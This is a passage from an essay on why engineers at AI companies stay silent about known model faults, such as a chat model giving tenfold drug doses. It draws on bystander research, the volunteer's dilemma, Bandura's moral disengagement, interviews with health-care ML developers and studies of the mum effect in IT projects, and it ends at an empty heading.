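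The finding is compatible with diffusion of responsibility. On average there were about 16 bystanders and fewer than four interveners, so most people did nothing, and the study did not test whether each person would have been more likely to act if alone. It also counted fairly small acts, such as a calming gesture, and many of the bystanders may have been drinking. More importantly for engineers, people in a street can see a fight and whether anyone has stepped in, while the other people on a testing team can't see that nobody has emailed the release manager.

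The closest evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) examined why managers often don't know about problems that are common knowledge among their staff. The researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. According to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), employees were less willing to raise an issue the more widely it was known. This held even after the researchers accounted for whether people thought speaking up was safe or would make a difference. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's peers had good relationships with managers, since any of them could then easily raise the issue.

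If this applies to AI companies, an approachable manager could make reports less likely, because everyone on the team would assume that someone had already mentioned the wrong doses. But a smaller sense of responsibility doesn't always mean fewer reports. In a Spanish study of about 1,560 people, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, participants imagined witnessing an assault either alone or with others. They rated the bystander's responsibility slightly lower when others were there (5.14 on average, compared with 5.45), but their intention to call the police was not significantly different. Engineers with an ambiguous test result may behave differently, because violence is an obvious reason to call the police, and saying you would call is easier than calling.

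### The volunteer's dilemma

Silence can also be a calculated choice. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) described a game in which a whole group benefits if one member makes a sacrifice, and linked the game's bad outcomes to diffusion of responsibility.

Suppose n engineers know about a fault in a model. If at least one reports it, each of them gains b, perhaps because the company avoids a scandal and no patient is hurt. Whoever reports it loses c, which is less than b. Each engineer would rather report the fault than let the model ship with it, but would most like a colleague to report it.

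If everyone reports with the same probability p, an engineer who reports gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 colleagues are silent too, which is worth b × (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium these must be equal, or everyone would choose the better option. Setting them equal gives:

- the probability that a given engineer reports: p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))
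- the probability that nobody reports: (1 − p)^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows what happens if reporting costs a fifth of what it gains, so that c/b = 0.2.

| Engineers who know | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Adding engineers makes it less likely that anyone reports the problem. But the chance that nobody reports never exceeds 20%, because in equilibrium the chance that all of one engineer's colleagues stay silent is always the cost of reporting divided by its benefit (c/b), which is 20% here. The cost of reporting matters much more than the number of engineers. If it were four fifths of the benefit, a group of ten would all stay silent 78% of the time, and a group of two 64% of the time.

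Experiments contradict the prediction about large groups. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the game once for real money, in groups of three, 15, 39 and about 100. Everyone received €10 if somebody volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three and 21% in the group of about 100, for which the theory predicted less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of groups of three at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one.

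*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers at all. The game therefore explains well why each engineer might hold back, but it is a poor basis for claiming that larger teams report less.

It also rests on assumptions that often fail in companies:

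- **Everyone knows about the fault and how many others know.** The tester may be the only one who has read the answers. With n = 1 the theory says that the tester will report, but a tester who believes that nine others know will behave as if n = 10.
- **Everyone has the same costs and benefits.** A senior researcher may risk an awkward conversation where a contractor risks a job. If c is greater than b for the contractor, the contractor won't report even when nobody else knows. And most of the benefit goes to patients, so b depends partly on how much an engineer cares about them.
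- **Nobody has an assigned duty.** A tester whose job is to report faults also pays a price for silence. The game has other equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers and the rest rely on them, and naming one owner for safety is a way of reaching one of these.
- **One report is enough.** A manager may ignore a junior engineer but listen to three people who say the same thing.
- **Everyone decides once, at the same time, without talking.** Engineers with nine days left can wait to see what others do. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that gave groups of three two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of groups found one, but two thirds of those did so at the very last moment. A report the night before a release may come too late for anyone to investigate.

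Engineers who can talk to each other can also report problems together. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyzes a version of the game in which the burden on each volunteer falls quickly as more people volunteer. If that burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to succeed. A joint message from five testers may work this way, since it is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance and its senders are harder to punish.

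### Is nobody responsible, or is everybody?

Philosophers disagree about whether shared work leaves nobody responsible for an outcome (a "responsibility gap") or makes many people fully responsible for it at once.

The argument for a gap is that each contributor may lack something that blame requires. The data team didn't know how the company would use the model, the testers couldn't stop the release, and the executive who could stop it never saw the answers. If nobody had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm, it seems unfair to blame any of them for all of it. *No One to Blame* (2026), which sets out nine conditions under which organisations can't achieve accountability for AI, makes the related claim that responsibility shared among several roles, teams or levels of management becomes so diluted that no single person is answerable for a bad outcome.

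Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects an official's excuse that someone else would have done the same thing if they hadn't. If that excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and nobody is responsible for what they all did. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient cause been present. By the same reasoning, two engineers who both read the wrong doses can't excuse themselves by pointing at each other. One can be fully to blame for keeping quiet without reducing the other's blame, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that they divide between them.

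Ignorance and lack of power are also weaker excuses than they sound. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for an error they didn't foresee if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. People who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked their options. A tester without the authority to cancel a release can still report the problem to someone who has it.

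Thompson accepts, however, that an oil spill or a financial crisis can do more harm than people's individual mistakes, even added together, seem to justify blaming them for. Thompson proposes holding people responsible for the design of the organisation, by appointing overseers who must find and correct structural faults before they cause another disaster.

The case for a responsibility gap is weak when someone has found the fault. Thompson recommends describing outcomes more precisely. It may be impossible to say who is responsible for "harm from medical chatbots", but "nobody told the release manager about the tenfold dose" narrows the question to the few people who knew. A gap is more plausible when harm comes from a combination of parts that nobody tested together, because no engineer had anything to report.

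Even if this argument succeeds, it may not change what engineers do. Thompson warns that "if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". If ten engineers all read the tenfold dose, each may be fully to blame for staying silent, but the workplace studies suggest that each is less likely to speak up than if only one of them had read it.

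## How do engineers explain away their own responsibility?

An engineer who keeps quiet about a tenfold dose probably doesn't think of themselves as someone who lets patients get hurt. The psychologist Albert Bandura theorized that ordinary people hold back from wrongdoing largely because they expect to condemn themselves for it. But they can reason their way out of this restraint for one act while keeping their standards in the rest of their lives, which Bandura called moral disengagement. An engineer who does this may go from thinking "it would be wrong of me to keep quiet" to "keeping quiet isn't wrong here" or "this isn't my doing".

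### Bandura's eight mechanisms

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight mechanisms, mostly with examples from wars, executions and the arms trade. For each mechanism, the table adds a sentence that an engineer might say nine days before the chat model's release.

| Mechanism | How it works | What an engineer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The person presents the conduct as serving a good cause | "Millions of people can't see a doctor. They need this now." |
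| Euphemistic labelling | A mild name makes the harm sound minor | "It's a known limitation in the medical domain." |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the conduct look acceptable | "People get far worse advice from web forums." |
| Displacement of responsibility | The person attributes the act to someone in authority | "Management set the pass mark. I just run the tests." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each member of a group attributes the harm to the others | "Everyone on the team has seen these results." |
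| Distortion of consequences | The person ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | "Nobody would really take a dose from a chatbot." |
| Dehumanisation | The person stops seeing the victims as fellow human beings | "The people who ask it this stuff are idiots." |
| Attribution of blame | The person blames the victims or the circumstances | "We told them to consult a doctor. If they don't, that's on them." |

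Bandura thought that justification, euphemism and flattering comparison were together the most powerful mechanisms, because they can turn something shameful into a source of pride. An engineer who believes that an on-time launch will help millions of people may feel good about not reporting the model's wrong doses.

Dehumanisation is probably rarer in a software company than in a war, though Bandura thought bureaucracy and automation make people treat each other impersonally. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009), which analyses industries whose products or production methods harm health, also lists disparaging critics as a mechanism of moral disengagement. Engineers who hear their colleagues call the safety team alarmists may hesitate to sound alarmist themselves.

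People who morally disengage can still be very diligent. Bandura distinguished duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. He argued that a harmful organisation works best with staff who feel the duty but not the accountability. So a manager can't assume that the most conscientious tester is also the most likely to report problems.

Distance from the victims also makes disengagement easier. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority ordered participants to hurt another person, and they obeyed less often when they could see and hear the suffering. An engineer usually sees the harm only as a percentage. Bandura thought disengagement was easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. In an AI company, that could describe the team lead who reads the tester's message and must decide whether to pass it on.

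### Does disengagement predict silence?

Researchers mostly measure disengagement with questionnaires and treat the score as a fairly stable trait. Bandura objected because in his theory disengagement is something people do about a particular act. The scores do predict misconduct, however. *Moral disengagement in ethical decision making* (Detert, Trevino and Sweitzer, 2008) surveyed 307 business and education undergraduates in three waves and found that those who scored higher made more unethical decisions. Students with more empathy tended to score lower, and more cynical students tended to score higher.

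In *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) developed an eight-item scale of moral disengagement, the tendency to justify one's own unethical behavior, and tested it on several kinds of misconduct. In one study, MBA students imagined being a junior trader whose supervisor asks them to send a client a fax with fraudulent information. Eighteen percent wrote that they would send it. The odds of this answer roughly doubled with each extra point on the seven-point scale, even after the researchers accounted for the students' moral reasoning and ethical outlook.

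In another study, supervisors and coworkers rated how often 141 employees in a range of industries did things such as falsifying receipts, taking property or hurting someone on purpose. The employees' disengagement scores correlated at 0.47 with the supervisors' ratings and 0.52 with the coworkers', accounting for about a quarter of the variation in each. When students reported their own cheating, lying and stealing a month after taking the questionnaire, the correlation was 0.31, or about a tenth of the variation.

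Moore and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone reported a problem. The fax exercise came closest, since some students wrote that they would voice concerns to others, but the researchers only compared those who would send the fax with everyone else. Whistleblowing could even count as misconduct on their scale, which includes "discussing confidential company information with an unauthorized person". That could describe an engineer who tells a journalist about the wrong doses.

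Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, combined the research on moral disengagement at work. People who disengaged more also misbehaved more and were less likely to help in ways their jobs didn't require. The second result is more relevant to reporting, which is often voluntary, but helping a colleague with a deadline is much safer than telling a manager to delay a launch. Euphemism was more strongly related to misconduct than justification or diffusion of responsibility, although few studies had compared the mechanisms.

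Moral disengagement could matter less for silence than for fraud. A trader who sends a false fax needs some way to feel all right about it, but an engineer who says nothing may just be afraid of losing their job and not be making excuses. Bandura distinguished the power to refrain from harm from the power to do good at a personal cost, and reporting usually requires the second.

*The suspension of morality in organisations* (2024) describes four studies that did measure silence, the largest of 3,050 workers in 113 organisations, and concludes that people who see their organisation as morally disengaged are more likely to keep silent. This finding is about how workers see their employer, not how they excuse themselves. According to Dialogue Review's *How unethical practice is normalized*, a summary of the research, employees in such organisations may be concerned about a practice but think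 that speaking up would be disloyal or futile. If so, many of the silent workers felt that something was wrong and had not explained it away.

### Forty developers of health-care models

The most detailed evidence about AI developers comes from health care, where companies sell models that predict, for example, which patients will get worse or return to hospital. For *Not in my AI* (2022), Nichol, Halley and colleagues recruited 40 developers at 15 US organisations between July 2019 and July 2020 and interviewed them about harms, benefits and regulation. Most worked for health-care software companies, and 16 were in high-level management, so many had more power over a product than the tester in the drug-dose case. The interviewers didn't ask directly about responsibility, but many of the developers brought it up.

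Many developers said models could harm patients through bias, inaccurate predictions or loss of privacy. Some of them then played down the risk or their own part in dealing with it. Nichol and colleagues sorted the ways they did this into eight types. The last column of the table gives a condition that would make each statement a fair description rather than an excuse.

| Type of statement | What a developer said | When it would be fair |
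|---|---|---|
| *Playing down the risk* | | |
| Health care is no different from other fields | "your financial data is out there too" | The harm really is no worse than in those fields, and people there manage it well |
| The status quo is worse | It is scarier that a person can decide "based on their gut" | Someone has compared the model with the people it would replace or assist |
| The benefits justify the risks | The developer wanted to see "machine learning helping medicine" | The benefits are real, and nobody could get them with less risk |
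| Not in my AI | "I really don't see a huge amount of risk" | Someone has tested this model for the harm |
| *Playing down one's own role* | | |
| The model doesn't make decisions | "It totally leaves it in the clinician's hands" | The clinician can spot a wrong answer and overrule it |
| The problem is how others use it | "we intend them to be used for general good" | The harm comes from misuse and not from ordinary use |
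| Not my job | "I'm not like a health economist type of person" | Somebody else has the job and knows about the problem |
| Regulation prevents harm | "there's federal laws in place to prevent that" | A law covers this product and somebody enforces it |

Other developers accepted responsibility. One said that if a model wrongly flagged a patient and the patient then went through a distressing treatment, the culpability "at least partly does lay on our shoulders". Another said that data scientists have "tremendous powers", because the people they work for don't understand the setting that trades missed cases against false alarms. This developer would rather see insurance claims paid than denied, and would tune a model to favor paying them.

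In a later analysis of the same interviews, the researchers found that 28 of the 40 developers (70%) had made at least one morally engaged statement. Most of these statements only showed awareness that an issue had a moral side. Fewer also acknowledged responsibility, dealt with a conflict of interest or mentioned an opportunity to act.

In their first paper, Nichol and colleagues reported almost no overlap between developers who made engaged statements and those who made disengaged ones. Together, the two results suggest that the disengaged statements came from little more than a dozen people, unless the researchers changed their definitions between the analyses. The researchers couldn't say what distinguished the two groups. It could have been education, experience of health care, or position in the company.

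Few of the developers who recognised a moral issue described doing anything about it. One who did had helped another team choose what its model should predict, and steered the team away from costs. Others worried about misuse but didn't know how to prevent it. One wondered how to keep genetic data away from insurance underwriters, and another concluded that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do". Nichol and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have known how to act or may have felt unable to.

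The developer who mentioned federal laws had first "raised that to the company" with some coworkers, and they were reassured by the thought that the law would prevent the harm. So Nichol and colleagues classified a statement as disengagement even though the speaker had already reported the concern internally. The same developer also appears among their examples of moral engagement, for saying that they probably wouldn't work at the company if its products didn't benefit patients.

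Nichol and colleagues note that the statements resemble Bandura's mechanisms, but they do not claim that those mechanisms operated in anyone's mind. In a companion paper, *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) say they didn't design the study to measure how common such views are. All 40 developers worked in the United States, mostly for private companies, and the interviews are now more than six years old. The researchers also classified statements by how they presented the speaker's responsibility, without checking whether the statements were true.

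### When it really is the clinician's decision

Some of these statements are true. If a hospital pharmacist checks every dose a model suggests against the patient's weight and records, the pharmacist does decide. A developer who says so is describing the job correctly, and calling that "disengagement" would be unfair. Whether it is an excuse depends on several things:

- Whether the speaker has checked. "There are no serious risks in decision support" is a finding if someone has looked for them, but otherwise it's a guess that happens to suit the speaker.
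- Whether the person they name could prevent the harm. That person needs to know about the problem and have the time and authority to act on it.
- Whether the division of work existed before the problem. A written agreement that the medical team reviews all doses is better evidence than a tester's sudden discovery, after finding three wrong ones, that doses must be somebody else's area.
- Whether the speaker would accept the same reasoning from others. Suppose a supplier knew that its model gave tenfold doses and told nobody because testing was the customer's job. A tester who would be furious with the supplier can't use the argument on their own behalf.

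The pharmacist passes these tests only if they know what kinds of mistakes the model makes. A parent who asks a chat model how much medicine to give a child has no pharmacist, so "the clinician decides" is false for that product, even if it was true for the developer's previous product.

The health-care developers themselves gave reasons to doubt that clinicians are always a reliable safeguard. Nichol and colleagues report in the companion paper that some worried doctors would lose their skills by relying on models, or would stop responding to alerts because there were too many. One developer was frightened by models that predict well when nobody knows why. Another thought clinicians should understand the details of any algorithm they use, which would be hard if the developers can't explain it either.

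The claim that regulation prevents harm was also doubtful. Nichol and colleagues explain that the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical software covered only a fairly small subset of these tools, and that the developers they interviewed mostly knew little about the laws that applied to their products.

Even when the pharmacist has the final say, the tester still owes them a warning that the model sometimes gives ten times the right dose. A pharmacist who doesn't know to look for that error may miss it on a busy night.

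### Does the excuse come before the silence?

Challenging engineers' excuses might lead to more reports if those excuses cause their silence. But if engineers stay silent for another reason, such as fear, and only find an excuse later, taking it away would mostly make them feel worse.

Bandura argued that people don't ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves, because fear of self-condemnation holds them back. Some of the evidence fits this order. Moore and colleagues gave people their questionnaire up to a month before recording what they did, so the scores couldn't reflect excuses for those decisions. But they could reflect excuses that people had developed for earlier misconduct.

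Experiments are better evidence of cause, because the researcher controls who gets an excuse. In the experiments that Bandura reviews, people did more harm when an authority took responsibility for the consequences, and they gave stronger punishments when a group shared responsibility for setting them. Those people were doing something harmful on request, though, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on engineers staying silent about a problem. A researcher could tell some testers, but not others, that another team also checks a model's medical answers, then compare how many in each group report wrong doses.

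Wanting to do something can also lead people to find reasons why it is acceptable. Insurance Journal's *How People Rationalize Bad Choices* (2019) reports a series of experiments in which Detert, Martin and their colleagues found that people were more likely to use disengaged thinking to break their own standards when they had more to gain. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch could therefore find "it's a known limitation" more convincing than an engineer without one would, and so not report the problem.

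In the combined research, disengagement was associated with less guilt before misconduct, as Bandura predicted. But Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people who disengaged more reported more guilt and shame after misconduct. If the excuses are mainly meant to make people feel better afterwards, they don't seem to work very well. Alternatively, people who disengage more may do worse things and so have more to feel guilty about.

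Over time, it may stop mattering whether the excuse comes before or after the misbehaviour. *Withstanding moral disengagement*, a study of how bad behaviour at work becomes routine, describes a cycle in which misbehaviour leads to disengagement, which leads to more misbehaviour. Bandura gives the extreme example of a prison guard who strapped the legs of condemned men to the chair in 126 executions. At first he thought about it when he got home, but in the end "it was just another job". An engineer who doesn't report a wrong date in a history answer, and tells themselves that all models make mistakes, already has an excuse for not reporting a wrong drug dose.

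Silence is particularly hard to study this way because it has no definite start. A tester with nine days left to report a problem can put it off each morning without ever deciding not to report it. Some of the reasons they give on the last day may have influenced them from the start, and others may have occurred to them that afternoon. An interviewer a year later would have trouble telling which were which, and the tester might not know either.

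### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

Engineers who have doubts about a project can also appeal to the fact that the company could replace them. Unlike most of the excuses above, this one doesn't require them to deny that the model is harmful or that they are helping to build it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If I refuse to work on this model, the company will find someone else who will.
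2. That person will do at least as much harm as I would.
3. It is wrong to do something only if doing it makes the outcome worse.
4. Therefore it isn't wrong for me to work on the model.

The claim that the company will find someone else is often true, since companies do replace engineers who quit. Suppose half of all qualified people would refuse the work, and each decides independently. A company that can ask five of them has a 97% chance of finding someone who accepts. If only two people know the system well enough to finish the work in nine days, the chance falls to 75%. So the claim is less convincing when the work is urgent or requires rare skills. Its truth also depends on how many other engineers believe it, since each is easy to replace partly because the others have decided that refusing is pointless.

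Replacing someone also takes time. If the model would give 150 wrong doses a day, delaying the launch by two days would prevent 300 of them, as long as it doesn't also delay the eventual fix.

It is less clear that a replacement would do as much harm. The new engineer might be more careful, in which case the doubtful engineer should perhaps step aside. If the replacement would be less careful, the doubtful engineer has a reasonable case for staying, but they then have to be more careful in practice. Keeping quiet after finding the tenfold dose would be the same failure they feared from a replacement.

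The most controversial premise is that an act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. People who judge actions entirely by their consequences may accept it, though they would still have to count the effects of setting an example. Many others think a person shouldn't take part in serious harm even when it would happen without them. Most people would not excuse a thief who said the car was unlocked and somebody else would have taken it. Thompson's objection to this defence, that an excuse that works for one person works for everyone, also applies here.

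An engineer whose visa or family income depends on the job might lose a great deal by refusing to work on a doubtful project, and achieve very little. That is a good reason not to demand that everyone resign, but it does not show that the work is harmless or that the engineer has no part in it.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it applies only to refusing to do the work. A tester can report the wrong doses and keep testing, so the company has no need to replace them. The fact that somebody else would do the work doesn't show that they would report the fault. If the tester left without telling anyone, a replacement might run different prompts and never see the tenfold dose.

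To apply the argument to reporting, engineers need a different first premise, such as "if I report it, they'll release the model anyway". This is the expectation behind acquiescent silence, and in some companies it may be accurate. But a report is pointless only if that outcome is nearly certain. If the tester thinks a message to the release manager has only a 5% chance of getting the wrong doses fixed, sending it would still prevent, on average, seven or eight of the 150 a day.

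## Does feeling responsible make an engineer more likely to report?

Feeling responsible probably does make an engineer more likely to report a problem, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In most of the experiments, people who felt personally responsible for passing on bad news were more likely to say they would do it. Field studies also found that employees who feel responsible for improving their workplace do more to change it. But a repeat of one important experiment found the opposite, and the best-documented experiments used students and imaginary projects. Nobody seems to have tested the question on people who build AI models.

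### From "someone should" to "I will"

Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence*, proposed a model of whistleblowing that covers both the decisions of employees who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing and the reactions of the people in charge. In 1985 Dozier and Miceli described the employee's decision more closely, building on Latané and Darley's research on bystanders. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, summarises their account as three steps that a person goes through after becoming aware of wrongdoing:

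1. The person judges whether someone ought to report it.
2. The person considers whether they are responsible for acting.
3. The person becomes more or less willing to report it.

Researchers who use this model measure its first two steps with separate questionnaire items. One item for the first step is "Even if it is not me, I believe someone should tell my boss", while one for the second is about "my personal duty" to tell the boss.

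In 2003 Smith and Keil adapted the model to software projects. They suggested that four things affect whether a person thinks the boss ought to hear about a problem: the risk, the time pressure, how badly someone has behaved, and how much more the person knows than the boss. Their version also covers failing projects where nobody has done anything wrong, so it fits problems with AI models better than the original does.

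People are generally reluctant to pass on bad news, and the model has to explain how they overcome this. In 1970, the psychologists Rosen and Tesser found this reluctance in a laboratory experiment and named it the "mum effect", after "keeping mum about unpleasant messages". In a later review, Tesser and Rosen suggested that people hold back to protect themselves, to spare the person who would hear the news, or to follow social norms. So an engineer whose job is safe might still tone down a report because the colleague who trained the AI model has worked on it for six months and sits at the next desk.

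Park gives the example of CONFIRM, a failed IT project with technical and performance problems that never came to senior management's attention, although several team members apparently knew about them. More careful monitoring of the software would have achieved little, because people working on it had already found the faults.

### Students and failing projects

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) started this line of research with an experiment described in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*. They varied how much damage would follow if a person kept quiet about a troubled project, and how much wrongdoing the person had seen. They looked at reporting both inside and outside the organisation. People who felt more responsible for reporting were less reluctant to do it. According to Park, the researchers' model explained 24% of the variation in people's willingness to report.

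Park's dissertation describes two later experiments in more detail. In one, which Park ran with Im and Keil, 159 undergraduates in the United States imagined working on a software system with two main modules and finding major defects in one. The researchers varied whose module it was and whether the customer would receive the system in one month or twelve.

In the other experiment, 155 students imagined finding a serious bug a week before their company's software went out to customers. For some, the software controlled a radiotherapy machine, and the bug could give patients a lethal dose. For others, it managed clients' savings, and the bug could bankrupt them. The share of patients or clients affected was either 99% or one in a billion. The boss disliked hearing about bugs, the company had fired people for reporting them, and nobody would know if the student kept quiet.

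The table gives the main results. The figures in its third and fourth rows are path coefficients, which estimate how much, in standard deviations, one measure changes with another. In the module experiment, for example, students who felt one standard deviation more responsible were about half a standard deviation more willing to report.

| | Faulty module | Dangerous bug |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 159 | 155 |
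| What the researchers varied | Whose fault it was, and how much time was left | The type of harm, and how many people it affected |
| Effect of "someone ought to report this" on felt responsibility | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Effect of felt responsibility on willingness to report | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Variation in willingness that the whole model explained | 32% | 51% |

These are large effects by the standards of psychology. However, the researchers only measured how responsible students felt, rather than varying it, and they did so in the same questionnaire as willingness to report. A student who had already decided to tell the boss might therefore have concluded that it was their duty. The questions were also so similar that it would be odd for a student to agree that "it is my personal duty to tell my boss" and then say they were unlikely to do it.

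Park's correlations raise another doubt. If the model is right, thinking that someone ought to report a problem should make people willing to report it mainly by making them feel responsible. But in the module experiment, willingness correlated more strongly with thinking that someone ought to report the defects (0.66) than with feeling responsible (0.50). Among students who agreed equally strongly that someone ought to report them, the correlation between responsibility and willingness would be only about 0.17. The same calculation for the dangerous bug reduces the correlation from 0.67 to about 0.43. Felt responsibility may therefore matter a good deal when lives or savings are at stake, but little when the likely harm is a late delivery.

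Students were also more willing to report a lethal bug that affected nearly every patient (6.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7) than one that affected one patient in a billion (5.1). Their ratings of how serious the impact would be did not differ significantly between bugs that could kill people and bugs that could bankrupt them. This suggests that the engineer with three wrong doses in 200 could be more likely to report the problem after working out that it means 150 wrong doses a day than after being reminded that medicine is a serious matter.

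Students who described themselves as more moral also felt more responsible and were more willing to report. Those who generally liked talking to people were not significantly more willing, so a company can't expect its most talkative engineers to be the most likely to report problems.

The strongest evidence against the model comes from *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016), which repeated the first experiment almost exactly. As before, people who thought someone should share the bad news felt more responsible for sharing it, though only with somebody inside the organisation. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell a person in their chain of command. Greater wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible people felt. Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals, and the laws that followed them, may have made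 people more sensitive to wrongdoing since 2001.

It's hard to know how much weight to give this result. Park's experiments suggest the opposite, but they tested different scenarios, while Petter and colleagues tried to reproduce the original one. People who feel responsible for a project may want to fix a problem before their boss finds out. If so, the same feeling could lead them to report a problem in one situation and quietly fix it in another.

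### When the fault is one's own

An engineer who feels responsible for the patients who will use a model has a reason to report a mistake that puts them at risk. But the engineer can also feel responsible for making the mistake, and this feeling, called fault responsibility, is a reason to hide the mistake.

Park, Im and Keil's module experiment tested the effect of fault directly. Some students read that an outside supplier had written the faulty module and was contractually responsible for any delay. Others read that the module was their own responsibility. All of them knew they could lose their job if the company found them responsible for a delay.

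Students who could more easily show that the defects weren't their fault felt more strongly that someone ought to report them (a path coefficient of 0.35) and were more willing to do so themselves (0.16). Including the indirect effect through felt responsibility, the total effect on willingness is about 0.26. This is smaller than the effect of feeling responsible for reporting, but it is better evidence of causation because the researchers randomly assigned which students were at fault.

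Besides fear of blame, the obvious explanation, Park offers two other reasons why feeling responsible might discourage reporting. People who feel responsible for a problem tend to work harder at solving it, so they may put off telling anyone while they look for a fix. People responsible for a failing course of action also tend to commit more resources to it. An engineer who chose the faulty training data might spend eight of the nine days before release retraining the model, intending to report the problem if that doesn't work. By then there may be no time for anyone else to check the result.

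The tester in the drug-dose case can report more easily because somebody else caused the fault. But testers can have fault responsibility too. If the same tester approved an earlier version of the model without noticing the same errors, people might respond to a report now by asking why they weren't told last time.

Many companies build products on models licensed from other developers. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, concluded that employees may be more likely to tell their managers about a problem when an outside supplier is at fault, as long as the supplier can't hide it completely. This seems to conflict with Widder and Nafus's interviews, in which AI engineers treated harms from other people's components as somebody else's job. Both could be true, because an engineer has less reason to hide a supplier's fault and less reason to look for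 one.

Telling a team that "whoever built this is responsible for it" could discourage the person who made the mistake from reporting it, though the manager may think it encourages reporting. Park advises managers not to focus too much on whose fault a problem is.

### What employees do at work

Studies of real workplaces avoid some of the weaknesses of studies that use imaginary projects. In *Taking Charge at Work* (1999), Elizabeth Morrison and Corey Phelps studied 275 white-collar employees from different organisations. Employees who felt more responsible for bringing about change did more to improve how their workplace operated, according to their coworkers. So did employees who were more confident in their own abilities, and those who believed senior managers were open to suggestions.

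The coworkers' ratings are valuable because they don't depend on people's opinions of themselves. But taking charge mostly means things like introducing a better procedure, which managers tend to welcome more than a report that could delay a launch.

Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh distinguished two kinds of speaking up in *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, a 2012 study of 239 employees in China. Promotive voice means suggesting improvements, and prohibitive voice means warning about practices or mistakes that could do harm. The researchers collected data at two points in time to see whether employees' feelings predicted what they did later. Feeling obliged to bring about constructive change was most closely related to suggesting improvements. Warnings were most closely related to psychological safety, the shared belief that a team won't punish or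 humiliate people for raising problems.

Telling the release manager about a tenfold dose is a warning, so the study supports a more limited claim than it might seem to. A strong feeling of obligation might lead an engineer to propose better medical test questions but not to report what the current ones have revealed. This is only one study, though, and Chinese employees may differ from those elsewhere in how they treat warnings to a superior.

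### Saying and doing

*Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. It compared what predicts whether people intend to blow the whistle with what predicts whether they do. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to intentions than to actions.

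This is a problem for the student experiments, which measured only intentions. If felt responsibility follows the same pattern, its effect on real reports is probably well below the 0.49 and 0.57 in Park's results. The students' answers also look optimistic. Those who imagined the widespread lethal bug rated their willingness to report it at 6.3 out of 7, although they had read that their company fired people for doing so. They risked nothing by giving that answer, whereas an engineer who reports a problem might lose their salary.

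The scenarios also made the problem easier to recognise, because students read that they had found a serious bug and how many people it would harm. The tester with three wrong answers in 200 must first work out whether they are serious. Students could also only say how likely they were to tell the boss, while a real engineer could ask a colleague, work late on a fix, or contact the supplier.

Auditors of IT projects show that people can feel a duty to report problems without acting on it. Reporting bad news is much more central to their job than to most engineers' jobs. In one survey, auditors agreed that detecting and reporting runaway projects was part of their role, with an average answer of 4.13 out of 5. For *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) later interviewed 42 auditors by telephone and asked roughly 30 of them about blowing the whistle on troubled projects.

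Many of the auditors were unwilling to report problems. One said that telling an executive vice-president to cancel a favourite project would probably be "career suicide". Another had reported a problem once and "wound up standing on the unemployment line". This auditor had a house and a family to pay for and had decided not to risk it again. Others did speak up, and one said, "that's just my job, I do that all the time".

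Keil stopped interviewing when no new themes emerged and did not try to recruit a representative sample, so we can't estimate from the interviews what share of auditors stay silent. The interviews do show that a person can accept the duty to report a problem, fully understand the problem, and still decide not to report it.

People may also be poor judges of what makes them speak up. Chicago Booth Review describes surveys by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which participants consistently misjudged how important certain factors were in whistleblowing. An engineer who tells an interviewer "I'd report it, because I'd feel responsible" may be wrong about why they would report the problem, as well as about whether they would.

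### Developers of AI software

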